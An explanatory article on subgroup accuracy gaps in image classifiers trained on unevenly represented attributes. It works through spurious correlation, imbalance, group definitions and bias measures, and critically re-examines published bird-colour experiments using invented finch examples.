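# Subgroup accuracy gaps in image classifiers trained on unevenly represented visual attributes

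## Classes, attributes and groups

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as a list of bird species or hair colours. Developers usually judge it by its overall accuracy, the share of new photographs it labels correctly. A classifier with high overall accuracy can still mislabel most photographs of one kind, which tends to happen when that kind was scarce in the training data. A subgroup accuracy gap is the difference between a classifier's accuracy on one kind of photograph and its accuracy on another kind or overall.

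### The data and its three parts

Training a classifier requires images labelled with the correct class. The best-known collection of such images is ImageNet. According to *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021), its creators took category names from WordNet, a database of English words, and gathered candidate photographs for each name from search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr. They then paid about 49,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to decide whether each photograph showed the thing named.

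Image datasets are normally uneven in some way. When researchers say "ImageNet", for example, they usually mean a 1,000-category selection from a 2012 competition, in which 118 categories are dog breeds and three are kinds of person. The selection reflects computer-vision researchers' interest at the time in telling many similar classes apart.

For training, such a dataset is a list of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ its correct label. Developers divide the list into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. They use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, such as those with different numbers of layers or those saved at different points in training. They use the test set only at the end, to measure the accuracy they report in the paper. Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs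 pasted onto land or water backgrounds, has 4,795 training images, 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images.

The textbook Deep Learning with Python explains why two parts are not enough. Every time a developer changes a setting because of the validation score, a little information about the validation images leaks into the model. After many rounds, the model does artificially well on those images, although it never trained on them directly. Only images that played no part in any decision give a fair figure. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, summarizes the practice as a rule that developers may do anything with the training set and then rank the models on the test set.

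A test accuracy figure applies to a particular mix of images, which matters a good deal for subgroup gaps. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* chapter explains that the usual theory assumes training and test images come independently from the same distribution, meaning the same underlying mix. Without some such assumption, good results on one set of images would be no reason to expect good results on another. Barocas and colleagues describe a team that rebuilt the ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as it could. Every model the team tried did worse on the new images, by a margin equal to about five years of progress in the field.

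### Standard training

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on each image. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. When that probability is 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. At 0.5 the loss is about 0.69, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

Standard training looks for the model $f$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training images:

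$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's output for image $i$, and $\ell$ is the loss, which compares this output with the correct label. The procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), since "empirical risk" is the statistical term for average loss on the observed data. In practice, an algorithm changes the parameters in many small steps, each lowering the loss on a small batch of images.

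The formula gives every image the same weight, $1/n$, however common or unusual it is. The only label in the formula is $y_i$, so if the dataset also records the colour of each bird or the background behind it, standard training does not use those annotations.

### The two parts of a network

The classifiers in this field are neural networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. All the layers except the last form the feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer turns the features into a class prediction.

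The last layer is simple. Write $\phi(x)$ for the list of features that the extractor computes from image $x$. For each class $k$ the last layer multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$s_k(x) = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest score $s_k$. In ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, $\phi(x)$ has 2,048 entries, so a two-class task needs 4,096 weights in the last layer, while the feature extractor has millions. Suppose one of the 2,048 features is high whenever a bird is yellow. If that feature's weight for some species is large and positive, it raises that species' score for any yellow bird, regardless of the bird's other features.

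Because the last layer is separate, researchers can replace it without changing the extractor. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) uses only this approach, fitting linear models, called linear probes, to the features of an existing network. If a new last layer does well on images where the old one failed, the features must already have contained the necessary information.

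Almost everyone in this field starts from a pretrained network. In pretraining, a network learns from a large general dataset such as ImageNet. In fine-tuning, as described in the *Fine-Tuning* chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, a developer gives the network a new last layer with one output for each class of the new task, sets that layer to random values and trains the whole network further on the new, usually smaller dataset. For example, in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for both of their image benchmarks, so their extractor already detects edges, textures and shapes before fine-tuning begins.

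### Four groups of invented birds

The class is what the classifier has to predict, and an attribute is any other visible property of the image. A property such as colour can be the class in one task and an attribute in another. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) use CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with hair colour as the class and gender as the attribute. In *Is Fairness Only Metric Deep?*, Dullerud, Roth and colleagues (2022) use bird photographs, with species as the class and plumage colour as an attribute.

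A core feature, unlike an attribute, is the part of the image that determines the class, and it still does so when the attribute changes. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treat every image as the product of core features and a list of attributes, and assume that the core features relate to the class in the same way in training and in testing. "Feature" here means something in the picture, such as the shape of a bill, which differs slightly from its meaning above. The network may or may not compute a number that corresponds to it.

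In an invented example, finch species A has a curved bill and species B has a straight one, and both species include yellow birds and blue birds. The class is the species, the attribute is the colour, and the core feature is the shape of the bill. (People often use plumage to help identify real species.) Two classes and two colours give four groups. The training set and the test set each hold 1,000 images, with the same proportion of each group, and a classifier gets the following made-up results.

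| Group | Images in each set | Correct in the test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A, yellow | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Species A, blue | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Species B, yellow | 250 | 245 | 98% |
| Species B, blue | 250 | 245 | 98% |

The classifier labels 941 of the 1,000 test images correctly, an overall accuracy of 94.1%. But it mistakes 40 of the 50 blue birds of species A for species B, and these mistakes make up more than two thirds of its 59 errors.

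The arithmetic behind this is general. Overall accuracy is the sum of the group accuracies, each multiplied by the group's share of the test images:

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n} \times \text{accuracy}_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of test images in group $g$. Blue birds of species A are 5% of the images, so even total failure on them could cost no more than five points of overall accuracy. The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%. On a test set with that mix, a classifier could get every one of them wrong and still reach 98.8%. The training loss breaks up in the same way, with each group's average loss counting in proportion to the group's share of the training images.

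Overall accuracy also depends on the proportion of each group in the test set, even when the classifier stays the same. If the invented classifier is tested on 250 images from each group and its accuracy on each group is the same as before, its overall accuracy drops to 78.5%.

### What counts as a group

In the finch example, a group is a combination of class and attribute value. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues define the term this way in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), as do Sagawa and colleagues, and most of the benchmarks follow them. With $|\mathcal{Y}|$ classes and $|\mathcal{A}|$ attribute values, there are $|\mathcal{Y}| \times |\mathcal{A}|$ groups. Each entry in the dataset then becomes a triple $(x_i, y_i, a_i)$, and someone has to supply the attribute value $a_i$ for every image.

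Yang and colleagues point out that a subgroup can also consist of all the images of one class, or all the images with one attribute value. Dullerud and colleagues group their birds by colour alone, across all species. This is sensible when there are many species, because crossing each species with each colour would leave many groups tiny or empty. But it changes the measured gap. The invented classifier scores 98% on yellow birds and 85% on blue ones, a gap of 13 points. When the birds are grouped by both species and colour, the gap between the best and worst groups is 78 points. Grouping by colour alone gives a smaller gap because the 250 easy blue birds of species B hide most of the failure on species A. Subgroup gaps from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each study defined its groups.

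A minority group is a group with few training images. The worst group is the one on which the model has the lowest test accuracy. They are the same group in the finch example, but they can differ, because a small group may be easy to classify and a large one may be hard. Counting the training images is enough to find a minority group, but finding the worst group requires testing the model.

Real networks behave like the invented classifier. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with standard training and measured an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on the worst group. A developer who looks only at the average can miss this gap both when choosing a model and when reporting its accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues used standard training and chose models by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with attribute labels. These models reached 73.5% on the worst group,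 averaged over two image benchmarks and two text benchmarks. Choosing by average validation accuracy instead, with the same training procedure, lowered that result by 15.6 points.

The finch example leaves three questions open. The first is what kind of unevenness causes the failure. Blue birds of species A are rare in the training set, with 50 images out of 1,000, but colour is also a clue to the species, since 250 of the 300 blue birds belong to species B. Either fact might be the cause. The second is how to measure the failure, since 94.1%, 85% and 20% are all correct accuracy figures for the same classifier. The third is why training produces the failure. The low weight of a small group in the average loss cannot be the whole explanation, because the Waterbirds network that scored 60.0% on its worst test group had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 of the waterbirds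 on land.

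## Four ways an attribute can be unevenly represented

A dataset can be uneven because a colour is rare or because the colour is linked with a species, and either can occur without the other. Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic kinds of unevenness, which real datasets often combine.

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute goes with a class in the training data but not in the test data.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some attribute values are much rarer than others in training, but equally common in testing.
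- **Class imbalance:** some classes are much rarer than others in training, but equally common in testing.
- **Missing attribute values:** a value turns up in testing that never occurred in training, such as a green finch. Yang and colleagues call this attribute generalisation.

All four definitions compare the training data with the test data, so a colour that is equally rare in both does not count as a shift, although a classifier may still do badly on images with that colour.

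### The Bayes decomposition

To show how each kind affects a prediction, Yang and colleagues start from Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of class $y$ for an image $x$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)} \cdot P(y)$$

They then split the image into its core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and its attributes $a$. The probability of seeing both together is the probability of the core features times the probability of the attributes given those core features. Applying this rule above and below the fraction line splits the formula into three terms:

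$$P(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute}} \cdot \underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class}}$$

The core term measures how much more common these core features are in class $y$ than in the data as a whole. By assumption, it is the same in training and testing. The attribute term measures how much more common the attribute is in class $y$ than overall, among images with the same core features. The class term is the share of images that belong to class $y$.

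Two invented training sets of 1,000 birds show the terms at work.

| | Species A, yellow | Species A, blue | Species B, yellow | Species B, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| Second set | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50 |

In the first set, guessing the species from colour alone gives the right answer 90% of the time. In the second set, colour does not help predict the species, but blue birds are scarce.

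Suppose the photographs are blurred, so a bill appears to have the right shape for its species only 80% of the time, regardless of the bird's colour. One photograph shows a blue bird whose bill looks curved, which indicates species A. The core term for species A is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the class term is 0.5.

In the first set, 10% of species A birds are blue, compared with 26% of all birds whose bills look curved. The attribute term is therefore 0.1/0.26, or about 0.38, and multiplying the three terms gives a probability of 0.31 for species A. Someone who knew the training proportions exactly would call this bird species B, even though its bill suggests species A. In the second set, 10% of both species are blue, so the attribute term is 1 and the probability of species A is 0.8.

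The second result poses a problem for the four-way scheme. Yang and colleagues place attribute imbalance in the attribute term, alongside spurious correlation, and conclude that it lowers confidence for rare attribute values. Yet they also point out that the term equals 1 for any attribute independent of the class, as colour is in the second set. The rarity of blue appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. If scarcity does harm, it must do so in another way. The formula uses exact probabilities, but a network has to estimate them from images, and it learns less about bills on blue birds from 50 blue birds per species than it would from 450.

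Class imbalance is simpler because it changes only the class term. With 900 birds of species A and 100 of species B, a bird whose bill looks straight has only a 31% chance of being species B, even if colour is uninformative.

If the training set has no blue birds, the attribute term for a blue bird is zero divided by zero, so the training data can't determine its value. If blue birds are missing only from species A, the term for that species is zero and the formula assigns every blue bird to species B, which is the most extreme form of spurious correlation.

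### Measuring each kind

The usual measures come from information theory. The entropy of a label, $H$, is the average uncertainty about its value, which is 1 bit for two equally common classes. The mutual information $I(A;Y)$ is how much knowing the attribute $A$ reduces uncertainty about the class $Y$. In the first set, knowing the colour reduces uncertainty about the species from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. In the second set, it is zero.

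For spurious correlation, Yang and colleagues use normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one:

$$\text{normalised } I(A;Y) = \frac{2\, I(A;Y)}{H(Y) + H(A)}$$

Normalised entropy measures the two kinds of imbalance. It is the entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of possible values, and it equals 1 when all the values are equally common. The test for missing values is whether the test set contains any group that the training set lacks.

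| Training set | Normalised mutual information | Normalised entropy of the attribute | Normalised entropy of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| Second set | 0 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Finches of the earlier example | 0.16 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The earlier finch example has a mild form of both problems. Waterbirds has three of the four kinds at once. Its mutual information is almost the same as the first set's, about 0.53 bits, but its normalised mutual information is higher because its classes and backgrounds are uneven and so have less entropy.

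These measures are poor guides to the size of the resulting accuracy gap. CelebA and MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs taken indoors or outdoors, have similar normalised mutual information scores of 0.11 and 0.13. Yet with standard training, Yang and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 57.6% on CelebA and 82.1% on MetaShift. CelebA's classes are much more uneven, which may explain part of the difference. The measures also do not reflect how easily a model can detect the attribute, which matters because a model cannot exploit a correlation with something it cannot detect.

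### Why the two cases need different remedies

In the first set, the developer wants the model to give colour less weight. Counting each unusually coloured bird nine times would do this, since colour would then carry no information about species. The same approach would help little in the second set, where colour already carries no information about species and counting each blue bird nine times adds no new blue birds. The developer needs more photographs of blue birds, or a feature extractor that detects a bill equally well on birds of either colour. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found on real data that rebalancing the last layer helped with spurious correlation and class imbalance but not with attribute imbalance.

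A theoretical model supports the distinction. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, represent the core feature and the attribute as two noisy measurements with bell-shaped errors. They then work out the linear classifier with the highest accuracy on a given training mix. When the two classes are equally common and mirror each other, as in the first set, the accuracy on a group is

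$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 + s\,\tau\, m_2}{\sqrt{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}}\right)$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure how clearly the bill and the colour can be read, and $\tau$ is the weight on colour relative to the bill. The sign $s$ is $+1$ for birds with their species' usual colour and $-1$ for the others, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $m_1 = m_2 = 2$, the best classifier for the first set has a $\tau$ of about 0.39. It correctly classifies about 97% of the birds with the usual colour and 79% of the others. For the second set, the best $\tau$ is zero, and accuracy is 92.1% in every group, the same as with balanced data.

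Pan and colleagues computed the group-balanced accuracy for 117,649 training mixes in this model. About a tenth of them reached at least 91.8%, so many uneven mixes are nearly as good as the balanced one. But the calculation assumes that the classifier knows the proportions exactly, so it leaves out the accuracy lost by learning from only 50 examples.

The loss in accuracy from underrepresenting a group seems to vary a great deal. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. On a set of chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. On a set of skin images, a model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data included none from that source. A group's rarity in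 the earlier training data, the starting model's accuracy on it, and its class imbalance did not consistently predict whether more data from that group would help.

Alloula and colleagues propose that the effect of a group's share of the training data on accuracy depends on how far apart the groups are in the pretrained network's features. If yellow and blue finches of one species have nearly the same features, whatever the last layer learns from yellow birds also works for blue ones, so the scarcity of blue birds in the second set may not cause an accuracy gap. They prove a version of this claim for the case where only the last layer changes. In their experiments, sensitivity to a group's share also rose with the distance between groups, but the evidence that the distance causes the sensitivity is still preliminary.

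### When is a correlation spurious?

It is odd to call the link between plumage and species spurious, since plumage is real evidence of species. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, uses a common formal definition of a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the class, and plumage does not meet it.

Researchers do not agree on a definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 4% defined the term by causation, its usual meaning in statistics. Some 44% asked whether the correlation holds on new data, 36% whether it is relevant to the task, 28% whether it does harm, and 18% whether a person would use it. (Some papers used more than one test.)

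**Causation.** *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, describes a non-causal feature as one that often occurs with a class but does not cause it, "nor vice versa". By this test, a background pasted behind a finch is spurious, but the finch's plumage colour is not, because its species causes the colour through its genes.

A second causal test gives a different result. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) considers whether the label changes when someone changes only the feature. Dyeing a blue finch yellow does not change its species, which suggests that colour is spurious. But filing down its bill would not change its species either, so by this test the core feature looks spurious too. Eisenstein, who works with text, notes that where the label causes the input, one can reverse the test and ask whether the feature would change if the label did. Colour and bill both pass this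 version, since both would change with the species. Neither version separates the feature the developer wants the model to use from the one that leads to mistakes.

A developer can instead require the prediction to stay the same when the attribute changes. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) writes this as $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$, where $X(z)$ is the image as it would have been with attribute value $z$. Someone must first decide that an attribute, such as colour, should not affect the prediction.

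**Stability.** *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a simpler rule, which counts a correlation as causal if it holds in both training and testing, and as spurious otherwise. Yang and colleagues use a definition of this type. Whether plumage colour is spurious then depends on where people use the classifier. It is good evidence in the region where the training photographs were taken, but poor evidence on an island where half of species A is blue.

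Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely specify the settings in which a correlation has to hold. No correlation holds in every conceivable setting, not even the one between bills and species. A stable correlation can also be unwelcome. Online comments that mention minority groups are consistently more likely to be abusive, but a filter that relies on this will also block harmless comments about those groups. Unstable features can still be useful. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) uses predictions from stable features to exploit unstable ones. In its causal analysis, the unstable features are effects of the class, as plumage is.

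**Purpose.** Bell and Wang conclude that "spurious" describes a mismatch between a model and what its developer wanted. A team counting finches may accept a classifier that infers species from colour, but a team studying whether species A is turning blue cannot use one, however accurate it is on average. The objection to this definition is that no measurement of the data can settle a disagreement between the two teams. Bell and Wang also observe that researchers usually look into spuriousness only after a test set has exposed a failure. In practice, calling an attribute spurious can therefore mean little more than that it caused an error someone noticed.

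In the first set of birds, the blurred bill identifies the species 80% of the time and plumage colour does so 90% of the time. When they disagree, colour is more likely to be right, so the classifier with the highest overall accuracy follows colour alone. On birds from the same population it is right 90% of the time, though it misclassifies every unusually coloured bird. If the share of usually coloured birds changes to $q$, its accuracy becomes $q$, while a classifier that looks only at bills stays at 80%. Relying on colour is therefore an error for overall accuracy once $q$ falls below 80%, and for worst-group accuracy whenever there are any unusually coloured birds. Anyone who calls a correlation spurious needs to specify both the setting and the accuracy measure that matters.

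### Gaps with other causes

An accuracy gap between two groups does not prove that the training data represented them unevenly. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes a model that classified chest X-rays less accurately for one sex than for the other. The model was using chest drains and heart-monitor wires as signs of disease, and these were more common in one sex than the other. When researchers balanced the test images for drains and wires, the gap disappeared.

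Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into three parts:

$$\text{error}_g = \text{noise}_g + \text{bias}_g + \text{variance}_g$$

Noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make with the available information. Bias, in this statistical sense, is error from using a type of model that does not suit the group. Variance is error from chance features of a particular training sample. Having few blue birds in the training data mainly raises variance, which more photographs of them would reduce. If blue birds live in dark forest where cameras capture the bill poorly, the problem is noise, and the developer needs better cameras. Chen and colleagues prove that when two groups differ in noise, no model can equalise their errors without extra information or deliberately departing from the best classifier.

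They also suggest telling these causes apart by plotting each group's error against the number of training examples, $n$. The error usually follows a curve of the form $\alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$, which flattens out at $\delta$. If two groups' curves flatten out at different levels, more data of the same kind will not close the gap. Chen and colleagues tested their methods on data about income, hospital mortality and book reviews, but noise is harder to estimate in photographs.

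Labels can also be noisier for one group, for example if experts often disagree about blue finches. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) shows that in a model with a single feature, equal error requires $n_0 = (\sigma_0^2/\sigma_1^2)\, n_1$, where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the group sizes and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the spreads of their label noise. A group with twice the spread of the other needs four times as many examples. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) finds that even adding the same noise to everyone's features in a regression can raise one group's loss more than another's, if the groups differ in average, spread or size.

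Real photographs mix these causes. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) reports on wildlife photographs from Kenya whose labellers sometimes disagreed. Training on unbalanced rather than balanced data generally helped common species and hurt rare ones, typically by 5 to 10%. Including images with less agreement among labellers improved accuracy, most of all on difficult test images, probably because strict filtering removes the hard photographs a model needs to learn from.

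### Groups that remain harder on balanced data

Both problems in the two bird sets would disappear if the groups were equally large and group were unrelated to class. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, tested whether an accuracy gap can remain even then. They trained a separate model on each of two equally large groups and recorded the difference in test accuracy, $\tilde d$. Then they trained one model on both groups and recorded the difference again, $d$. The ratio $k = d/\tilde d$ is above 1 if training on both groups together widens the gap and below 1 if it narrows it.

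Bell and Sagun's first experiments used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of animals, plants and objects. A network could easily distinguish flowers from aquatic mammals but had difficulty distinguishing medium-sized mammals from carnivores. They combined the two pairs into one two-class task, with one category from each pair in each class. The easy and hard pairs thus formed two groups of equal size, and group membership did not predict the class. The network eventually classified every training image in both groups correctly. On test images, it was still less accurate on the hard group, and the gap was wider than after training on each pair separately.

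Across 30 such tasks, the ratio $k$ was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much simpler network. LeNet's narrower gap is only weak evidence in its favor, because the simpler models had poor accuracy overall and may have performed about equally badly on everything. The gap widened modestly in ResNet-18, and most of it already existed when the groups had separate models.

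It was hard to predict which images a network would classify less accurately, and counting the images or even inspecting them would not have revealed the gap. The distance between the average images of two classes explained only about 6% of the variation in how well ResNet-18 told them apart, and the ranking of pairs by difficulty differed between types of model.

Bell and Sagun found similar gaps in photographs of people. They trained ResNet-18 to estimate age on FairFace, a dataset of faces with annotators' judgements of race. They gave every racial group the same number of images and the same distribution of ages. The model was least accurate on faces annotated as black, and the accuracy gap between this group and all but one of the others was wider than when a separate model was trained on each group. On Dollar Street, which shows household objects from homes around the world, joint training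 also widened the gap between the poorest quarter of households and the rest. This evidence is weaker because there were too few images to match object types across income groups.

These experiments show that equal counts do not guarantee equal accuracy, but the model may not be the only cause, because groups balanced on one attribute can still differ in another, such as lighting or image quality. In FairFace, Bell and Sagun reduced the gap by deliberately using about 1.6 times as many black-annotated faces as faces from any other group. Sampling those faces twice as often from the balanced set also helped, though less than adding new photographs.

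## Experiments on bird colour and other colour attributes

Dullerud and colleagues measured how well neural networks recognise birds of twelve colours in CUB-200, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They chose CUB-200 because researchers already use it to compare methods, and they note that bird colour does not correspond to any real fairness problem. Their benchmark, finDML, also includes photographs of cars and two collections of faces.

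The paper describes two experiments on birds. One removed most of the training photographs of 50 randomly chosen species, regardless of colour, and the other compared birds of different colours. The paper's headline gaps, up to 21% and up to 45.9%, both come from the species experiment.

### Deep metric learning

The networks in finDML learn by deep metric learning. Each network turns a photograph into an embedding, here a list of 128 numbers. Training places embeddings of the same class close together and those of different classes far apart, rather than teaching the network to name classes. Because only distances matter, a system can recognise a new species or face by comparing it with stored examples, without further training.

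A typical loss for this purpose is the triplet loss. It takes an anchor image $a$, a second image $p$ of the same class and a third image $n$ of another class:

$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + \gamma\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two embeddings and $\gamma$ is a margin, set to 0.2. If two birds of the same species are 0.5 apart and the bird of the other species is 0.6 away, the loss is 0.1. Once the other bird is at least 0.7 away, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect. A variant called margin loss compares distances with a boundary that the network learns.

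Dullerud and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 in this way and then froze it. They fitted ordinary classifiers, such as logistic regression, to its embeddings so that they could look for gaps in both the embeddings and these "downstream" classifiers.

They used three measures of the embedding:

- **Recall@1** is the share of images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. For a colour group, the neighbour can be a bird of any colour.
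- **Normalised mutual information (NMI)** compares the true classes with clusters that an algorithm finds in the embedding. It uses the formula given earlier for colour and species, with clusters in place of colours.
- **Feature uniformity** measures whether the embeddings vary in many directions or only a few.

For the third measure, let $s_i$ be the share of the variation along direction $i$ (technically, the normalised singular values), with $D$ directions in total. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a perfectly even spread and the actual one:

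$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{D} \log \frac{1/D}{s_i}$$

An even spread scores 0, and lower is better. With two directions and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is about 0.51. Scores are harder to compare between groups of different sizes, because 25 photographs can vary in at most 25 directions.

### Removing photographs of 50 species

In the first experiment, Dullerud and colleagues picked 50 species at random and removed 90% of their training photographs. CUB-200 has about 59 photographs per species, half of them for testing, so this left roughly three per species for training. They gave the other 150 species more photographs to keep the total the same, and repeated the procedure with ten random selections. In the control, all species kept their usual number of photographs.

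They then trained the downstream classifiers on the original, balanced photographs, so any remaining gap had to come from the embedding. The table shows this gap between the 150 species and the 50 species, in percentage points, for two losses and a logistic regression classifier.

| Measure | Margin loss, control | Margin loss, 50 species cut | Triplet loss, control | Triplet loss, 50 species cut |
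|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 1.7 | 21.2 | 1.9 | 15.9 |
| NMI | −0.1 | 11.2 | −0.1 | 10.3 |
| Downstream accuracy | 1.4 | 13.1 | 1.6 | 17.9 |
| Downstream precision | 33.9 | 39.0 | 33.6 | 41.0 |
| Downstream recall | 36.0 | 42.4 | 35.7 | 45.9 |

The cut clearly harmed performance on the 50 species, but neither overall accuracy nor the uniformity measure showed this. With margin loss, overall accuracy rose slightly, from 81.5% to 82.7%. The two groups' uniformity scores differed by about 0.04 in the control, and the difference disappeared after the cut.

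Dullerud and colleagues conclude that balanced data downstream cannot repair a biased embedding, which is hard to reconcile with later successes in retraining only the last layer. The results in their supplement suggest a weaker conclusion, because the accuracy gap depended heavily on the downstream classifier. With the same margin-loss embeddings and the same balanced data, the gap was 4.3 points for a support vector machine, 13.1 for logistic regression and 32.5 for a random forest. A method that fits separate classifiers to the two groups of species reduced the gap to 0.3 ± 3.0 points, with an overall accuracy of 80.9%.

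### Why the control also shows a gap

The precision and recall gaps in the control are strange. Recall differed by about 36 points between the 50 species and the others, even though the 50 were selected at random, had as many photographs, and were classified with almost the same accuracy.

Recall for a species is the share of its photographs that the classifier labels correctly. Precision is the share of photographs labelled as that species that actually show it. Dullerud and colleagues combined the species' scores into one figure for each group by macro-averaging, which scikit-learn's documentation for *sklearn.metrics.precision_recall_fscore_support* defines as the unweighted mean over labels. They suspect this averaging caused the gaps in the control.

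Macro-averaged recall can differ widely between two groups of species even when the classifier is equally accurate on both. When the classifier mistakes a bird from the group of 50 species for a species outside it, that outside species can be included in the group's average with a recall of zero. Suppose the classifier is 82% accurate on both groups, and every outside species appears at least once as a wrong answer. Macro-averaged recall is then 0.82 × 50/200, or 20.5%, for the smaller group and 0.82 × 150/200, or 61.5%, for the larger one, a gap of 41 points. The real gap would be a little smaller because some species never appear as wrong answers.

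The headline 45.9% is one of these macro-averaged recall gaps. The control already had a gap of 35.7 points, so the cut added only about 10. The corresponding accuracy gap, a better measure of the harm, rose from 1.6 to 17.9 points.

Macro-averaged gaps can even move in the wrong direction. For the support vector machine on margin-loss embeddings, the cut raised the accuracy gap from 0.9 to 4.3 points but lowered the recall gap from 34.8 to 27.8. Macro-averaging is reasonable for weighting species equally when all of them are in the test set, but it is misleading for comparing groups that contain different numbers of species.

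### The colour experiment

The second experiment required one colour per photograph. CUB-200's colour annotations can list several "primary" colours for a photograph, so Dullerud and colleagues used the most frequent one.

The paper describes the dataset as "manually color imbalanced", but its supplement gives no procedure for removing birds of any colour. The published colour shares are almost identical in training and testing, so the imbalance appears to be the natural one. It therefore does not count as a shift under the definitions of Yang and colleagues.

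The table gives the results for margin loss with logistic regression, alongside those for PARADE, a correction method described below.

| Colour | Share of training images | Recall@1 | Accuracy | Accuracy with PARADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 21.2% | 77.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Grey | 19.2% | 75.4% | 79.6% | 79.0% |
| Brown | 18.1% | 77.9% | 81.2% | 80.4% |
| Yellow | 13.7% | 86.2% | 88.4% | 87.9% |
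| White | 13.4% | 70.6% | 73.7% | 75.2% |
| Blue | 5.6% | 84.1% | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| Red | 3.5% | 91.9% | 92.7% | 92.3% |
| Buff | 3.0% | 79.2% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Orange | 1.0% | 86.3% | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| Iridescent | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Olive | 0.5% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 60.0% |
| Green | 0.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dullerud and colleagues measured the gap between bird colours by subtracting the average score of the six worst-scoring colours from that of the six best. The gap in Recall@1 was 17.6 points with margin loss and 19.5 with triplet loss, and the gap in accuracy was about 15 points with either. A gap defined this way can never be negative, and chance differences between small groups enlarge it.

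Accuracy also has little to do with how rare a colour is. Green, iridescent, orange, red and blue are uncommon, yet they are among the six most accurately classified colours. Black, grey and brown are the three most common, and all three are in the less accurate half. Average accuracy is 87.9% for the six rarest colours and 81.7% for the six most common. Without green and iridescent, which both have perfect scores, the other four rare colours average 81.8%, almost the same as the common ones.

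A deeper problem is that each species seems to have only one colour. The share of each colour differs by at most 0.06 percentage points between training and testing. If colour varied much among photographs of the same species, a random split would usually leave larger differences. Green, iridescent and olive each make up about 0.5% of the photographs, the share one species out of 200 would contribute.

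The NMI scores also suggest that the green group contains a single species. Green birds score zero even though the classifier identifies every one of them. The formula gives zero for a single species because there is no uncertainty about species for the clusters to reduce. The reported NMI gap between colours, about 33 points with margin loss, is therefore meaningless. The olive birds' macro-averaged recall of 16% is also consistent with a single species, which the classifier identifies 66% of the time and otherwise mistakes for about three others.

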